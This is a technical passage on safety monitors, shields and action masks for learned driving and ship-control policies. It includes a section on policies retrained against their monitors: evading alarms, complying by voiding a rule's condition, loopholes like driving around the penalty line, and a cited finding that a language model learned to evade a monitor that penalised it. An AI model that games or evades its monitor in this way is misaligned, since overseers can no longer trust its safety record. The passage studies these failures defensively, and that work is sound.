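The first three estimates are close, but individual repetitions varied a lot. For unnecessary braking, the reported spread was ±0.21 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. For safe distance, the most common violation, 250 ordinary runs gave a smaller spread than adaptive splitting did.

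The method overestimated the probability of the rarest violation about sevenfold, though the reference value is uncertain because it comes from only about five violations in 100,000 runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy also found that the method often got stuck on this rule when they discarded too few or too many runs per round. All the remaining runs then had the same robustness, so the method could not rank them. Robustness that mixes distances and angles could cause similar trouble, because the ranking helps only if a lower value means that a violation is closer.

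An error in the estimated violation rate also distorts the estimate of how many alarms are correct. If a monitor detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of runs, about 3% of its alarms for the rarest rule would be correct at the estimated violation rate, but only 0.5% at the reference rate.

The vehicle in these tests followed an optimising planner, not a learned policy. Adaptive splitting would also work with a reinforcement-learning policy, since it doesn't need access to the controller's internals, but the simulator must be able to save a run and restart it partway through. The resulting rate would apply only to that policy in that scenario.

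Splitting also produces many violations, so engineers can check which ones a monitor misses. They cannot use these runs directly for conformal calibration, because the counting argument requires independent runs from ordinary driving. The copied runs share their beginnings and come from situations selected for being dangerous.

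## Making sure every action passes the monitor

A reliable warning can't prevent a violation if the vehicle can act without waiting for it. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, addressed the same problem in computer security. It described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device. Programs must be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

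A car's monitor can be bypassed unless it checks every command to the steering, brakes and accelerator, whichever part of the software issues it. REDriver did not meet this condition at the T-junction, where Apollo's stop command took priority over the plan that REDriver had checked. The simplest remedy is to let only the monitor send commands to the vehicle, so that the policy can only propose them.

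Protection from tampering has to cover the monitor's inputs as well as its code. A policy can change those inputs even when nobody is attacking the monitor. SMARLA uses the policy's Q-values as input, so retraining the policy changes them, and SMARLA's random forest no longer fits the new values. A monitor avoids this if it uses its own computer to calculate positions and speeds from sensor data. The policy still influences what the sensors detect, because it decides where the car goes. If it follows a lorry closely, the lorry hides the road ahead from both the policy and the monitor.

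The RSS distance check is a single formula that an engineer can read in full, unlike a neural network that predicts violations. Such a network is better suited to giving early warnings alongside a simple check than to replacing it.

When a monitor rejects a steering command at 30 m/s, the car still needs one, so the monitor must always have an acceptable command ready. Anderson's monitor needed no such fallback, because a program does without a file that the computer refuses to open.

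### Warning, correcting or masking

If a monitor only warns, the car still carries out the actions it flags, and the monitor prevents a violation only if the person it warns reacts in time. In the stop-line example, the car needs 26.25 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If a safety driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 22.5 metres before braking. The alarm therefore has to come at least 48.75 metres before the line, which is within 0.75 seconds of the car passing the 60-metre point.

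*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described two ways to control a policy's actions. A correcting shield checks each action the policy chooses and replaces any that are unacceptable. It works with an already trained policy that has no information about the shield. Alternatively, the policy can supply a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first acceptable one, as Tran and colleagues later did on the simulated motorway.

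A mask gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses one. Suppose the policy would accelerate with probability 60%, hold its speed with 30% and brake with 10%. If the mask rules out accelerating, the probabilities of holding speed and braking rise proportionally, to 75% and 25%. The vehicle then follows the policy's preferences among the permitted actions, whereas a correcting shield may substitute an action that the policy would hardly ever choose.

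A mask in this form works only for policies that choose from a finite list of actions, and it relies on the policy's own software to choose only permitted ones. Engineers therefore have to add a check after the policy to confirm that the chosen action was on the permitted list and that the list is still current.

If a monitor that only gives warnings crashes, the policy keeps driving unchecked, possibly without anyone noticing. If commands can reach the brakes only through the monitor, a crash blocks them, so a separate device has to start a fallback.

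### How a program computes a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the whole shield before the drive from two automata. One tracks whether the drive has violated the rule formula, and the other is a coarse model of everything the surroundings might do. The method treats driving as a game in which each state $g$ combines a state from each automaton. In each round, the surroundings produce an observation $l$, the vehicle picks an action $a$, and the game moves to the state $\delta(g,l,a)$. The vehicle loses if it ever violates the formula.

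The program starts with the set $F$ of states in which the vehicle has not lost, then repeatedly removes those from which the surroundings can force a loss:

$$W_0=F,\qquad W_{i+1}=\{g\in W_i:\ \forall l\ \exists a\ \ \delta(g,l,a)\in W_i\}.$$

When no more states can be removed, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. The shield permits exactly those actions that lead to a state in $W$.

One example of a shield controls a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. A valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once open, must stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since adding 6 litres to 94 would bring the level to 100 and break the rule.

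The motorway shield checked only one cycle ahead, so it could allow an action that made a later violation unavoidable. With the same calculation, it would have blocked that action because it leads out of the winning region.

From every state in $W$, at least one action keeps the system in $W$ whatever the surroundings do, so there is always an action the shield can permit. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if the surroundings could then force a violation.

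Both guarantees depend on the model. If the surroundings do something that the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. For example, if the model assumes that other cars brake at no more than 8 m/s², the shield stops protecting the vehicle as soon as a car ahead brakes at 9 m/s². This convention makes sense in the calculation because no shield can guard against surroundings without limits, but in a car, a violated assumption should trigger the fallback.

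The method also covers only rules that a vehicle can break at a definite moment, so a rule with "eventually" needs a deadline.

Alshiekh and colleagues' driving test was very simple. A deep Q-learning policy steered a car around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, with no other road users, and the shield kept it from hitting walls. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

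### How traffic enlarges the shield

Accounting for other vehicles makes the calculation much larger. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed shields for a simulated motorway on which the ego vehicle must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles. This rule is simpler than R_G1, where the required gap depends on the speeds of both vehicles. They stored each shield as a table of permitted actions, then converted it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

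| Motorway | Size of the table | Nodes in the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 |

Letting the ego vehicle vary its speed between 20 and 29 m/s made the table about 10 times larger on two lanes and 28 times larger on three. The calculation took 0.1 seconds for the smallest shield and 50 seconds for the largest.

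Real traffic is continuous, so engineers would first have to divide it into steps. Dividing 200 metres of road into steps of 1 metre, and speeds up to 40 m/s into steps of 1 m/s, gives 8,000 states for one other vehicle and 512 billion for three. Coarser steps reduce the number of states but make the shield more cautious. With steps of 10 metres, it has to treat a gap of 39 metres as if it were 30.

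The trees help keep the monitor small enough to check. About half the nodes are questions and the rest are answers, so even the largest tree has fewer than 300 questions. A person can read that many questions, but not a table of 232,216 entries. Building the trees still requires computing the table first. The tree sizes don't depend on the driving policy, so they apply to any policy used with these shields, but they don't measure how well it would drive.

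### Collision rules at sea as an action mask

A program can avoid the table by working out the permitted actions during the journey, for the current situation only. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, did this for ships. When two motor vessels are on a collision course, the international collision regulations distinguish head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. They determine which vessel has to give way and require the other, if there is one, to keep its course and speed. For a ship that has to give way to a crossing vessel, the formula is roughly

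$$\mathsf{G}\big(\text{crossing}\Rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{[0,130]}\,\text{turn\_right}\wedge\mathsf{F}_{[60,200]}\,\neg\text{collision\_course}\big),$$

with times in seconds.

A state machine tracks which rule applies and selects the action mask. When no rule applies, the policy can choose any combination of seven accelerations and seven turning rates. When the other vessel has to give way, the policy can only keep its course and speed.

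If the policy's ship has to give way, a search builds manoeuvres from 40-second segments, assuming that the other ship keeps its course and speed. Each manoeuvre starts with a turn of at least 20 degrees. The mask permits a turn if it starts a manoeuvre that takes the ships off their collision course without them touching.

A separate check drops that assumption and calculates every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes. If any of these positions overlaps with the path of the policy's ship, an emergency manoeuvre takes over.

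Krasowski and Althoff used reinforcement learning to train ten policies of each kind, then tested them on constructed encounters and on 49 encounters from recorded traffic off the US coast.

| Policy | Goal reached, constructed | Collisions, constructed | Violations per run, constructed | Goal reached, recorded | Collisions, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% |
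| No mask, compliance in the reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% |
| No mask in training, mask in the test | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 78.3% | 0 |
| Compliance in the reward, mask in the test | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 82.4% | 0 |
| Mask in training and test | 86.3% | 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 0 |

The masked policies never broke the encounter rules in either set of tests. In the constructed encounters, adding the mask only after training roughly halved how often the policies reached their goal. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the mask led these policies into situations they had rarely met in training. Policies trained with the mask avoided this loss. A ship that wrongly leaves its course adds one violation at every time step, so a single incident can count as many violations.

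The proof covers the encounter rules but not the emergency manoeuvre, because the regulations require a ship to minimise the risk of collision without defining how. In the constructed encounters, this manoeuvre was used in 6% of time steps under the policies trained with the mask and in about 10% under the others. No collisions occurred in the tests, but the proof therefore does not rule them out.

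The controllers were reinforcement-learning policies, but the mask would need several changes to work for road traffic. It handles only one other ship. With more ships, the regulations can conflict, because a ship may have to keep its course for one neighbour and turn away from another. A car meets several road users at once, so its mask would need to rank the rules by priority.

The ships also act only every 10 seconds and have a minute to judge whether an encounter will persist, while a car may have to brake within a fraction of a second. We can reasonably assume that a ship will hold its course for three minutes, but a driver may brake at any moment. Lane edges and kerbs leave less room for evasive manoeuvres than the open sea, so the search for one would fail more often. The mask would also have to allow for measurement errors, which Krasowski and Althoff exclude.

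A car that has stopped in a suitable place is usually safe for as long as it stays there, so a road monitor can check that its fallback brings the car to such a stop. In this respect monitoring is easier on the road than at sea, where the regulations define no such safe state.

### A permitted action in every state

An empty list of permitted actions leaves the policy with nothing to do. Logicians call a set of rules realisable if this can never happen:

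$$\forall o\ \forall h\ \exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h),$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $h$ is what the shield remembers and $a$ is the action. Shields computed from a winning region have this property automatically, but rules that people write by hand may not. The formula for amber lights, for example, left a car in the dilemma zone without a compliant action.

Testing can easily miss such gaps. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) built a shield for reinforcement-learning policies that steered simulated mobile robots past obstacles. One rule prevents collisions, and another keeps the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. The shield divides the possible actions into cells and treats all actions in a cell as the same, so larger cells rule out more actions. The table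 shows in how many of 500 runs the shield found no permitted action.

| Recent actions remembered | 3 cells | 5 cells | 30 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The version with 100 remembered actions and 30 cells never got stuck in 500 runs, but a formal check showed that it could. That many runs without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of runs fail.

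Kim and colleagues can run this check because they restrict the rules to quantities whose next value follows from the current state and the robot's action. In traffic, the next gap to the car ahead also depends on that car's driver, so the check would need limits on what other drivers can do.

Using fallbacks, a monitor can guarantee a permitted action without examining every state. The vehicle starts parked, which is safe. The monitor approves a new plan only if the vehicle could follow the first part of it and then carry out a checked fallback. If the next plan fails this check, the vehicle carries out the fallback from the last approved plan. The vehicle therefore always has a fallback available, as long as other road users stay within the assumed limits.

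The right fallback depends on the situation. Braking in the lane works on an open road, but a car that brakes halfway across a main road stops in the path of traffic. In that case, the fallback is to keep driving, so the monitor should let the car enter the junction only if it can get all the way across.

### When no action is free of risk

In dense traffic, every available action may carry some risk of breaking a rule. Rieder and colleagues' method therefore takes a risk threshold as a parameter, although they set it to zero for their motorway shields. The risk of an action is the probability of a later violation if the vehicle behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits every action whose risk is at or below the threshold. If all actions exceed it, the shield permits only the one with the lowest risk.

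A threshold for each action does not limit the risk of a whole drive. If a drive contains 100 decisions with an independent risk of 1% each, a shield with a 1% threshold permits them all, but 63% of such drives will include a violation.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can solve this completely. Suppose half of all drives lead to junction A and half to junction B. Each junction has a shortcut that always breaks a rule, and the overall probability of a violation may not exceed 50%. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts stays within the limit, but a policy that takes both breaks a rule on every drive. When the vehicle reaches A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at B, so it must either block a policy that is within the limit or let through one that is not.

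Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield uses worst-case assumptions about what the policy would do elsewhere. It keeps the overall risk within the limit, but in their tests it permitted no more than a shield that allows no risk. An optimistic shield uses best-case assumptions, tracks the risk already taken, and allows only the safest actions once the risk allowance is used up. It blocks few actions but provides a weaker guarantee. A shield built from recorded histories stays within the limit and permits more as histories are added, but it may need a great many of them. These results concern abstract decision models and would apply to a driving policy only as far as such a model describes the traffic.

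### Choosing the smallest violation

Sometimes every useful action breaks some rule. If a car has broken down in the lane, the ego vehicle must either cross the lane boundary or wait behind it. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) rank the rules and choose the trajectory that does best on the highest-ranked rule. Lower-ranked rules matter only when trajectories tie on all the higher-ranked ones. In their example, avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane.

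| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the car and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes the car at the same distance, does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the car | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The grades are coarse because, with exact values, a difference of a thousandth on one rule would outweigh any violation of the rules below it. The planner packs the grades into one binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. Progress takes three digits and the lane takes two, so the last column is 32 times the first grade plus 4 times the second plus the third. An ordinary optimiser can then look for the smallest number.

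The first two trajectories cross the lane boundary by the same distance, so ordinary robustness gives them the same value for the lane rule. Halder and colleagues tell them apart with a measure that also accounts for how long a violation lasts.

A monitor that rejects every plan with a violation would reject the best trajectory in the table, and the car would wait behind the obstacle indefinitely. The monitor must therefore use the same ranking as the planner. But it would then also let the planner break a rule when a compliant plan exists and the planner has failed to find it. Halder and colleagues recommend that a human operator or an automatic check approve every deliberate violation. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fallback that at least avoids a collision.

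Their vehicle follows an optimising planner, not a learned policy. A monitor could rank a learned policy's trajectories in the same way, but only if the policy proposes more than one.

### A checker small enough to prove

Rankings, fallbacks and predictions all make the monitor larger and harder to verify. Engineers can reduce this problem by adding a small, proven checker as the last step. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) present one for following distances. They verified it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Under the proof's assumptions, the checker accepts every safe gap and rejects any that could lead to a collision.

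Such a proof has to deal with cases that a plausible formula can miss. The safe distance in R_G1 compares the places where the two vehicles come to rest, but they can also collide before either has stopped. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², behind a lorry that drives at 25 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the formula requires

$$\frac{30^2}{16}-\frac{25^2}{10}+30\cdot 0.3=56.25-62.5+9=2.75\text{ m}.$$

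If the lorry brakes fully, it has slowed to 23.5 m/s by the time the ego vehicle's brakes act, and the gap has shrunk by 1.7 metres. It goes on shrinking until the speeds are equal. The vehicles therefore need

$$1.7+\frac{(30-23.5)^2}{2\,(8-5)}\approx 8.8\text{ m}.$$

A monitor using the formula would approve a gap of 5 metres, and the vehicles could collide. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this case because they assume that other vehicles brake slightly harder than the ego vehicle.

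A distance checker works with any controller, including a reinforcement-learning policy. However, the proof that the checker is correct does not cover the accuracy of its inputs. If a wet road halves the car's braking and the checker still uses the dry-road value, it will accept gaps that are too short.

### Verdicts that arrive late

A monitor also fails if its output is correct but comes too late. In the stop-line example, the monitor orders full braking 27 metres before the line, and the car needs 26.25 metres to stop. At 15 m/s, the car covers the spare 0.75 metres in 50 milliseconds. With a delay of 65 milliseconds, the upper end of the typical range for Aniculaesei and Elhajji's traffic-light monitor, the car would stop about 0.2 metres past the line.

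The monitor must therefore include its own delay in the stopping distance. Adding 65 milliseconds raises that distance to 27.2 metres, so the monitor must order braking one check earlier, at 28.5 metres. The calculation should use the longest delay rather than the average, because a monitor that evaluates a rule for every nearby vehicle has the most work in dense traffic, where a delay is most dangerous. For Kim and colleagues' shield, finding a replacement action quickly enough is still an open problem.

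If the monitor doesn't return a verdict in time, the vehicle should treat the action as rejected. Otherwise, actions will go unchecked whenever the monitor is overloaded. Waiting does little harm if the vehicle can continue with the last approved plan and its fallback. Each verdict also needs a time stamp, because a late approval may refer to a gap in traffic that has since closed.

### Errors that the policy and the monitor share

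A monitor cannot correct a mistake in the data it shares with the policy. Suppose the policy's perception misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the monitor has its own sensors with the same error rate, and the errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both, such as glare, both miss the pedestrian about once in 100,000 cases. Shared causes then account for almost all of the risk, so improving the monitor's own detector hardly helps.

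Kim and colleagues tested a proven shield on robots. They made one policy dangerous by removing its distance sensor, and it collided in 78% of runs. The shield still had the sensor and cut this to zero. With the rule against going in circles added, about 1% of runs ended in a collision, even though the shield obeyed its rules on every reading. These collisions happened because the sensor measures distance in a limited number of directions and can miss obstacles between them.

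For objects that the sensors do detect, the monitor can assume the worst values within the known measurement error. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle was travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind a car at 25 m/s, and the gap was 13.8 metres longer than required. If the gap may be 2 metres shorter than measured, the ego vehicle 0.5 m/s faster and the car ahead 1 m/s slower, the margin falls to 6.7 metres.

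An error margin does not help when the sensors miss an object entirely. A radar that measures the gap directly can detect some of the cars a camera misses, and it needs no neural network to recognise them. The monitor can also treat areas its sensors cannot cover as possibly occupied, but this makes the car drive more slowly.

### Handovers

Control of the car can pass between the policy, the fallback and a person, and an action may go unchecked at each change. Restarting the monitor also causes errors, because it loses the trace. If another car cut in one second before the restart, the monitor loses its record of the exemption in R_G1 and raises a false alarm. If the car has waited eight of the ten seconds it has to move off at a green light, the countdown starts again and the monitor misses the violation. The monitor should therefore keep its state where a restart cannot erase it, or assume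 the worst about the missing period.

If control returns to the policy too early, the car can also alternate between the policy and the fallback. This happens when the fallback brakes until the gap is just long enough and the policy then accelerates, which sets off the alarm again at once. Requiring a larger gap for the return than for the intervention prevents this. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency manoeuvre similarly ends only when the other ship is behind, moving away and far enough off. The policy should also have to propose a plan that passes the check from the current state, because any plan it made before the intervention assumed a different position and speed.

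A person who takes the wheel may have to break a formal traffic rule, for instance when a police officer waves the car through a red light. It makes sense, then, to let human commands override the monitor. The monitor should keep recording during the override so that the trace has no gap when the policy takes over again.

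## When the policy is trained against its own monitor

A monitor that checks every action can still lose much of its effect when engineers retrain the policy. Every monitor handles some dangerous situations better than others. Retraining changes how often the policy gets into each of them, and those that remain may be mostly the ones the monitor misses. This can happen without any intent to evade the monitor, because training optimizes only the reward, and undetected violations don't reduce it.

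### A safer controller in a less safe car

Engineers would like to assess the policy and the monitor separately. If the policy causes a dangerous situation every 1,000 km and the monitor resolves 99% of these situations, engineers would expect one crash every 100,000 km. After retraining the policy, they would only have to measure the policy again. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether this method works.

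The controller was a single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to drive in CARLA. The monitor was a conventional program with its own lidar. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and triggered emergency braking, but it did not check any traffic rules.

Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each on the same 2,400 trips. They first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. If it crashed, they replayed the recorded actions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so they knew the car would have crashed without the intervention. The monitor's coverage is the share of these crashes that it prevented.

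| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default traffic** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km, with the monitor | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
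| Coverage of the monitor | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Crashes per km, with the monitor | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2 alone, but with the monitor, C5 crashed 18% more often than C2. The same reversal occurred at the two traffic levels with more pedestrians. In default traffic, the car was about 4% worse with C5. Averaged over all four levels, the monitored car crashed 0.154 times per km with C2 and 0.174 times with C5. An engineer who reused the coverage measured on C2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for C5, 39% too low.

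The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the fall in coverage. Each controller made 600 trips at each traffic level. Even if every trip had ended in a crash, the 18% difference would be based on about 150 unprevented crashes for C2 and 240 for C5. The difference would then be roughly 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it at that traffic level, although it had the same sign at all four levels. The study also followed only one training run, with controllers that crashed every few kilometres at best. Terrosi and colleagues present the study as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

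The result applies directly to learned driving policies, because the controller was one. The monitor was not used in training, so its coverage fell even though the controller was not trained to avoid alarms. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on the alarms would make the problem worse. Their replay method also excludes crashes that the monitor causes. A controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard in front of other traffic.

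### How the two crash rates can move apart

Suppose a policy runs red lights for two reasons. Sometimes it brakes too late, and the monitor prevents 95% of these violations. Sometimes it follows a lorry so closely that the lorry hides the light, and the monitor prevents only 10% of those. Engineers then retrain the policy, which teaches it to brake earlier. The numbers in this table are invented:

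| | Late braking | Hidden light | Violations without the monitor | Violations with the monitor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 10 | 110 | 14 | 87% |
| After, same distance behind lorries | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| After, shorter distance behind lorries | 20 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 53% |

Lower coverage is therefore not harmful in itself. In the middle row, coverage falls because the policy no longer makes the mistakes that the monitor was good at catching, which makes the car safer. The car becomes less safe only if the number of missed violations rises, as in the last row.

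Penalising the policy for alarms adds an incentive to move towards the last row. If running a red light saves time worth 1 point and an alarm costs 5, the expected gain is $1-5p$, where $p$ is the probability of an alarm. The gain is −3.75 for late braking and +0.5 for a hidden light. A penalty of 20 would make both negative, but no penalty deters a violation that never raises an alarm. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalising a language model for a monitor's alarms during training can teach it to evade the monitor.

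### Complying by avoiding the condition

A policy can also avoid alarms without breaking the formula. A rule of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a policy can comply by making B true or by making A false. In the safe-distance rule R_G1, A includes the condition that the other vehicle is in the same lane, so a policy that is too close behind a lorry can comply by dropping back or by leaving the lane.

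Leaving the lane is often good driving. If the ego vehicle moves into a free lane to overtake, it no longer needs to keep a safe distance behind the lorry, because it would not hit the lorry if the lorry braked. Passing the lorry on the hard shoulder also makes "same lane" false, but a different traffic rule forbids this. If nobody has written that rule as a formula, the monitor reports no violation, because of a gap in the rule set rather than an error in R_G1.

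The formula is wrong if A becomes false while the danger remains. At roadworks, for example, an outdated map may place two cars in different lanes although one is directly behind the other. A policy could then follow at two metres without triggering an alarm. The definition of a predicate can create the same loophole. If R_G1 used only the centre of each car instead of its full width, a policy could tailgate with its car's centre just across the lane line and still hit the corner of the car ahead. The Tartu policies exploited a similar loophole when they drove around the line that triggered the red-light penalty.

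Rewards based on robustness, such as the one Huang and colleagues used to train their critic, can even favour the wrong way of avoiding A. The value of an implication is the larger of $-\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$. Take the earlier example of a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, with a required gap of 26.2 metres and the scaled version of the predicates. Assume that the value of "in front" is the gap between the bumpers, divided by 200 metres:

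| Gap | Value of "safe distance" | Condition in A closest to becoming false | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | −0.031 | no recent cut-in, 0.043 | −0.031 |
| 12 m | −0.071 | no recent cut-in, 0.043 | −0.043 |
| 4 m | −0.111 | in front, 0.020 | −0.020 |

The policy scores higher at 4 metres from the car ahead than at 20, because the car is then closer to no longer being "in front". Without changing lane, the policy can only reach that state by hitting the car. A collision penalty may outweigh this, but the reward from the rule still increases as the gap shrinks. Rewarding only the value of B whenever A is true would avoid the problem, though the policy could still gain by making A false.

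*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for such loopholes. Engineers use the reward to score a drive that contains the suspicious behaviour, then the same drive changed as little as possible to remove it. If people prefer the changed drive but the reward ranks it lower, the reward probably has a loophole. A reward fails this test if passing on the hard shoulder earns more than waiting behind the lorry. It does not fail for favouring an overtake in a free lane, because people don't object to that.

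Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of the reward functions, they could compare a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. None of the nine required the car to drive as safely as they estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States does.

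They saw no catastrophic loopholes in these papers, and suspect that designers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the policy behaved acceptably. Trial and error removes only the loopholes that someone notices, and subtler ones still turned up in 2026, as with the detours in Tartu.

Knox and colleagues also advise rewarding outcomes instead of ways to achieve them. By their count, 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits such as staying in the centre of the lane. Obeying the law is one of the outcomes they list for driving, so penalising violations of a rule formula targets something people want. But if engineers use the same formula as a substitute for avoiding collisions, the policy can raise its score without driving more safely.

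### Penalty, shield or neither

Engineers can use the monitor during training, as a penalty or a shield, or add it only at deployment. Penalties can improve the policy's own behaviour. In WiseMove, they roughly doubled the success rate of the stopping manoeuvre. But in Krasowski and Althoff's work on ships, rewarding compliance reduced violations only slightly. A penalty also gives the policy an incentive to break rules in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

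A shield blocks violations during training instead of penalizing them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of shielding on tasks other than driving. In one, an agent had to avoid slipping into lava. With shields that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1%, it earned a high reward early in training and committed few violations. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In another test, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid an adversary that was trying to catch it.

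What the policy learns under a shield depends on which action the training program records. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating towards a red light, the shield brakes, and the car stops legally and earns a good reward. If the program records "accelerate", accelerating looks like a good choice, but if it records "brake", the policy can learn from the correction. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own actions have to record the proposed action, while others can record either. An agent may therefore come to depend on its safety filter, which does no harm as long as the filter stays on.

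Adding the monitor only at deployment keeps the policy from learning to evade it or depend on it. But the policy may then perform worse. In constructed encounters, the ships reached their goal only about half as often when their mask was added after training. Terrosi and colleagues show that coverage can fall in this arrangement too.

If a car will always drive with its monitor, training the policy with that same monitor as a shield seems best. But the evidence comes from ships and simple games, and it doesn't show that the shield's coverage stays constant.

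### Removing the shield after training

Some researchers want to remove the shield once the policy has learned to act safely. A shield may be so restrictive that it blocks useful actions, and a policy without one is easier to analyse formally. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested removing the shield in six small grid worlds where an agent had to avoid obstacles or other robots without seeing its full surroundings.

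Two versions trained with the shield for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. One then lost it all at once. The other lost it gradually, as the shield stepped in with a falling probability and the agent received negative rewards for unsafe actions that got through. The table shows the average number of violations, with at most one per episode:

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
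|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradual removal worked far better than sudden removal, but only the permanent shield prevented every violation. The agents without a shield also had trouble learning the tasks at all, because rewards were rare. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better start rather than from learning what the shield forbids.

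*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the opposite result for a game between two snakes, in which the reward encouraged the agent to cut off the other snake. Shielded agents earned more reward while their shields were on. But in 1,000 test games without a shield, the agent trained without one did better than all the agents trained with one, including those that had lost 100 points for every blocked action. A possible reason is that the penalty applied to actions that could lead to a violation later, so the agents never experienced the violation itself.

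The two results are compatible. Carr and colleagues' agents kept training after the shield was removed and could learn from their mistakes, while the snakes' policies were tested without further training. A car cannot learn this way on the road, since its mistakes would be real violations. Running the policy in simulation without the shield is still useful for measuring how much the policy depends on the shield. Neither study involved driving, and neither gives a reason to remove a car's monitor at deployment.

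### Checking for drift after an update

Engineers can keep some rules out of training and use them only for testing. The argument for this is based on the general use of separate test data, not on an experiment with driving policies. If engineers withhold a whole rule, the policy may never learn to obey it, as happened with right of way in Tartu.

It may be better to train on one version of a rule and test on another, written by different people using different predicates. If compliance with the training version rises from 90% to 99% while compliance with the test version falls, the policy has probably learned to exploit a loophole. The test version loses its value if engineers keep adjusting the reward until the policy passes it, which is the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues warn can overfit.

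Counting how often A is true reveals whether a policy complies by avoidance. These numbers are invented:

| | Time steps in which A is true | Violations among those steps | Violations among all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| After retraining | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |

The overall violation rate has fallen by more than half, but the policy now breaks the rule four times as often when it applies. This check rests on arithmetic and doesn't show whether the policy avoids A legitimately, so someone has to look at the drives. The comparison also requires the same traffic for both policies, because emptier roads would make A rarer too. Tests on a single-lane road, where the policy cannot change lanes, show directly whether it can still keep its distance.

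The third check is to measure the monitor again after every policy update. This check has the most direct support, because Terrosi and colleagues showed how far off an old coverage figure can be. They conclude that engineers must assess the policy and the monitor together after each change. Conformal margins need new calibration runs for the same reason.

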